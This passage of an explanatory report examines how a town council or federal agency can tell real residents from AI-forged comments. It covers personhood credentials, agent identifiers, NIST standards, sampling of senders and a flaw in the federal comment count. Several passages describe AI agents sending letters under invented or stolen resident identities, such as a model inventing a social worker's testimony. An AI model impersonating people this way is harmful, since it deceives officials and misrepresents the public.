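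Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to help the clerk catch fraud. It would flag a letter from a resident with dyslexia who had a model tidy her writing, but miss the forged letters of 2009, because a temporary worker wrote those himself.

### Issuing and checking a personhood credential

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real and unique person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues base it on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. For example, a state could issue these credentials and a town council's comment website could accept them.

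1. A resident applies and shows evidence that she could only have obtained by appearing somewhere in person, such as a passport. The state checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
2. The state issues the credential, which she keeps on her phone. It stores as little as possible about who holds which credential.
3. When she comments, the council's website asks for proof. Her phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
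4. The website gives her a pseudonym that works only there. If she returns, it recognises the pseudonym and can refuse a second comment. The school board's website would see a different pseudonym, and the two websites and the state couldn't connect them even by pooling their records.
5. After a set period the credential expires and she has to prove herself again, which limits how long a thief or a buyer can use it.

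Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body controls who can take part online. If the council accepted credentials from three issuers, one person could comment up to three times, and the builder would need at least 200 people to produce 600 objections.

The builder could pay people to lend her their credentials. If she stands to save $400,000, renting 600 credentials at $20 each would cost her only $12,000. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can secretly lend their credentials, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots. But she would then have hundreds of accomplices, any of whom could talk to a reporter, so credentials would bring back some of the labour and witnesses that AI had removed.

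A holder can also verify herself and then let an AI agent use her account. The credential ties the agent's comments to a real person, but doesn't show that she read them.

### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Most residents of an American town have some identification, but an older resident without a smartphone could still be shut out. The council could make the credential optional, which Adler and colleagues think would reduce the harm. But officials might then give less weight to comments submitted without it, including those from people who couldn't get one.

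The cryptography hides the holder's name from the website, but it doesn't stop the website from tracking her through her browser. A dishonest site could also ask her to upload her passport, supposedly to renew the credential. And a tenant who fears her landlord may say nothing if she doesn't believe the system is anonymous, even though it would have protected her.

Issuers would hold considerable power, since a corrupt one could create credentials for people who don't exist and a hostile government could deny them to its critics. The best-known private system belongs to World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which scans people's irises to check that each person is unique. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* reports that regulators have often objected to how World collects this data, and criticises the company for seeking so much control while claiming to give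 it to individuals.

The credential also doesn't show where its holder lives. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor who studies community feedback, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code or for an answer that establishes the person's stake in the issue. A ZIP code reveals little about a resident, but a forger with a list of local names probably has their ZIP codes too. Mailing a code to the resident's home would provide stronger evidence, since a forger would have to intercept the mail, but it would take days and cost money. Adler and colleagues note that people could combine a personhood credential with a separate digital statement of where they live. The council would then know, without learning their names, that 600 different residents had commented.

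### From an agent to its operator

Personhood credentials can show that a person is behind an AI agent. They could also show that one person is behind 600 agents, if each presents the same pseudonym. But someone who wants to sue that person needs a name, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a credential alone doesn't supply one.

An agent identifier, a record attached to an AI agent that lets others find its operator or provider, is meant to fill this gap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it for the user). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described a possible record. It would start with a unique string for one running copy of the system, roughly equivalent to one chat session, and add information such as a description of the system, its past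 incidents, and the identifiers of any agents it created or that created it.

They explain how this would work with an agent that makes scam phone calls:

1. The user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps run by different companies, and tells each to call people.
2. The telephone company receives an identifier from each sub-agent and stores it with the record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the telephone company alerts the police.
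4. The police take the identifiers to the companies that run the sub-agents and obtain their logs, with a warrant if necessary.
5. The links between identifiers lead to the original agent, and its deployer's records lead to the user.

If the consultant's agent had an identifier, investigators could similarly trace the "Maria Lopez" email to the company running the agent and then to the consultant's account, without going through the email provider, the hosting service and the card issuer. Chan and colleagues say of their scam example that the police could probably have traced the callers' internet addresses anyway, so identifiers would mainly save time. Time matters a lot in the staircase case because the council votes in two weeks. But the trail would still end at the consultant unless his account named his client.

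Naming an operator publicly could endanger a whistleblower or an unpopular campaigner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that a trusted intermediary could check the operator's legal identity, link it to the agent, and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action. *AICID* (2026) describes a more open approach, a prototype registry that gives each AI system contributing to scientific papers a permanent number and a public page. The record should include the underlying model, the system's published work and the linked human operator.

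### Agents without identifiers

Honest operators would attach identifiers to their agents, but the consultant has good reason not to, because an identifier would expose an agent posing as a resident. He could also run the agent on his own computer, where no deployer would assign it an identifier, and ordinary email would still deliver its messages. Chan and colleagues propose that services limit agents without identifiers, for example by capping their requests, rather than block them completely.

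A council could require every online comment to come with either a personhood credential or an agent identifier. This would work on a website it controls, but the council would have to ignore ordinary email, which many residents prefer.

Identifiers can also mislead. If the consultant copied one from an agent belonging to a tenants' group, the group would appear to have sent the forged letters. Digital signatures make copying harder, but someone can still steal the secret keys behind them. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence, because innocent users may not have the expertise to show that the system is wrong.

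Someone also has to check the information that goes into the record. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Research from 2009 found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A "verified grassroots" seal for advocacy platforms could fail in the same way, since the platforms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to buy one.

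### Standards and trials in 2026

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). That February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, had proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The project's first paper focused on agents that operate inside organisations' own computer systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

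*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet can look up. A company can manage its own agents with local identifiers, but a town council has a harder problem because its clerk receives mail from strangers and so needs global ones. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that NIST's project excludes systems that consist only of a language model. It would therefore not cover a consultant who has a chatbot write letters and then sends them himself.

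In October NIST published ten principles for AI agent identity, which also cover consumer uses. Under these principles, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, have its own identity instead of using a person's password, and have its actions recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet run its demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

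Companies have moved faster, mainly to support online shopping and payments. A test version of World's AgentKit lets people who have had an iris scan give their AI agents proof that a unique human is behind them, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. Websites that accept the proof don't learn who the person is. World justifies the tool by saying that a few people used large numbers of agents to distort activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

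In June the identity company Proof launched x401, a set of technical rules that let a website request proof of who is behind an agent and what that person has authorised. The website's operator decides which proofs to accept, such as a verified name or membership of an organisation. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), which reproduces the company's claims, says Proof will submit the rules to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. Proof also offers signed records of what a person has approved. If such a record covered the full text of a letter, it would be good evidence that the resident had agreed to that letter and not just to "energy infrastructure" in general, which is what the North Carolina pipeline company claimed its supporters had agreed to.

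The Estonian government also plans to assign digital identities to agents, and China has announced a national standard with a unified identity system for them, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. None of these projects is designed to reveal who paid for a policy campaign.

### Asking a sample of senders

A council can ask people whether they sent an email without any new technology. The Southern California air district tried this with 172 of the people named on the 20,000 emails it had received. Five replied, and three of them denied writing the emails.

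Three out of five is 60 percent, but if the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of named senders who would deny writing their emails is roughly 15 to 95 percent, or 3,000 to 19,000 of the emails. The district was right not to draw a conclusion from so small a sample.

To estimate the share within five percentage points, a council needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384 replies

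where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence and 0.5 is the share that requires the largest sample. Because the batch contains only 20,000 emails, about 380 replies are enough. At the district's reply rate of 2.9 percent, staff would have to contact some 13,000 people, nearly two-thirds of the list.

Even then the answer could be badly wrong, because these calculations assume that people who reply are typical. Suppose 20 percent of the emails are forged. People whose names a campaign has stolen may be angry and reply 6 percent of the time, while willing senders reply 2 percent. If staff contacted everyone, they would hear from 240 of the 4,000 victims and 320 of the 16,000 willing senders. The overall reply rate would be 2.8 percent, close to the real one, but 43 percent of the replies would be denials, more than twice the true share of forgeries. The replies could also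 understate that share, because some forged emails may use the names of people who don't exist and so can't reply.

A council would do better to choose 100 names at random and try to reach them by phone, letter and home visit. Suppose staff reach 80 of them, and 48 deny writing. Between 48 and 68 of the 100 emails would then be false, depending on how many of the 20 people not reached were willing senders. There would also be the ordinary sampling error of up to about 10 points, but the council would still learn far more than it could from 560 self-selected replies.

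Finding out whether forgery is common takes even fewer conversations. If a tenth of the emails are forged, a random sample of 30 senders has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one victim. A clerk might manage 30 conversations before the vote. The air district asked its senders only after the board had voted. It is now considering human verification for all comments, according to Planning Magazine.

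Washington State already checks petitions by comparing a random sample of signatures with voter registration records, so the check doesn't depend on anyone replying. This works because the state has each voter's signature on file, whereas nobody has a record of how each resident writes emails.

### The federal comment count

Until September 2026, one person could add up to 999,999 to the public count on the main federal comment website. Marcum and Haddad compared archived copies of the site's code and found that on September 4 the agency in charge removed the question that allowed this. Six days later, the agency relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones.

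The agency didn't correct the old totals. The proposal that Marcum and Haddad used for their test still shows 1,037,743 comments received and only 4,477 posted. They also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules to see whether anyone had exploited the flaw before they publicised it. For most of them, the numbers of comments received and posted matched closely. But a maintenance order for a single aircraft model, the kind that usually attracts a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad couldn't prove that somebody had inflated the number, but they could think of no other explanation.

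A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can have an innocent explanation. The EPA received 121,798 comments on its 2026 proposal about which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095, mostly because it posts one example to represent thousands of identical letters.

The repair stops one person from adding a million to the count with a single form. But the new total is still a count of submissions, so a program that submits 10,000 comments will raise it by 10,000. To count people, the site would need something like a personhood credential, which would bring risks to privacy and access.

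### Relying less on volume

Officials could avoid much of this problem by giving less weight to how many messages arrive. One way is to answer each distinct argument once. The town clerk might find that the 600 emails make eight distinct arguments, such as that a second staircase raises rents or takes up bedroom space. The council would publish a response to each before voting, as federal agencies already do with significant comments. The builder would then gain nothing by sending the same argument many times.

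Under this approach, a writer's identity matters mainly when the writer offers personal experience as evidence, as with the social worker whom a model invented in the Idaho experiment. The clerk could therefore verify only the few senders whose testimony might affect the decision.

AI could still overload the clerk by producing 80 slightly different arguments instead of eight. Answering arguments also doesn't tell elected officials how many people care and how strongly, which they reasonably want to know. If 300 tenants have each had smoke in their stairwell, that number is part of the evidence.

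A random panel of residents could supply some of this. Afzalan told Planning Magazine that public engagement should be deliberative, meaning that people should discuss an issue before giving their views. The town could mail invitations to 2,000 randomly chosen addresses and pick 24 of the volunteers so that renters, owners and age groups are fairly represented. The panel would spend two days hearing from firefighters, builders and tenants, and paying each member $150 a day would cost $7,200. Ireland used a panel of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion before voters repealed the ban in 2018.

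A panel largely solves the identity problem because officials choose whom to invite and then meet them, so the builder can't get her 600 agents onto a panel of 24 people. She could still try to influence the members, particularly if their names are public, and AI is good at persuading people in conversation. Whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing papers also has influence and should be named. The people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. And 24 people are too few to measure public opinion precisely, so a narrow majority on the panel is weak evidence of what most residents think.

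A panel also takes weeks to organise, so a small town could convene one only for its most important decisions. For an ordinary vote, the council could publish its answers to the main arguments and have the clerk call 30 of the people who wrote in.
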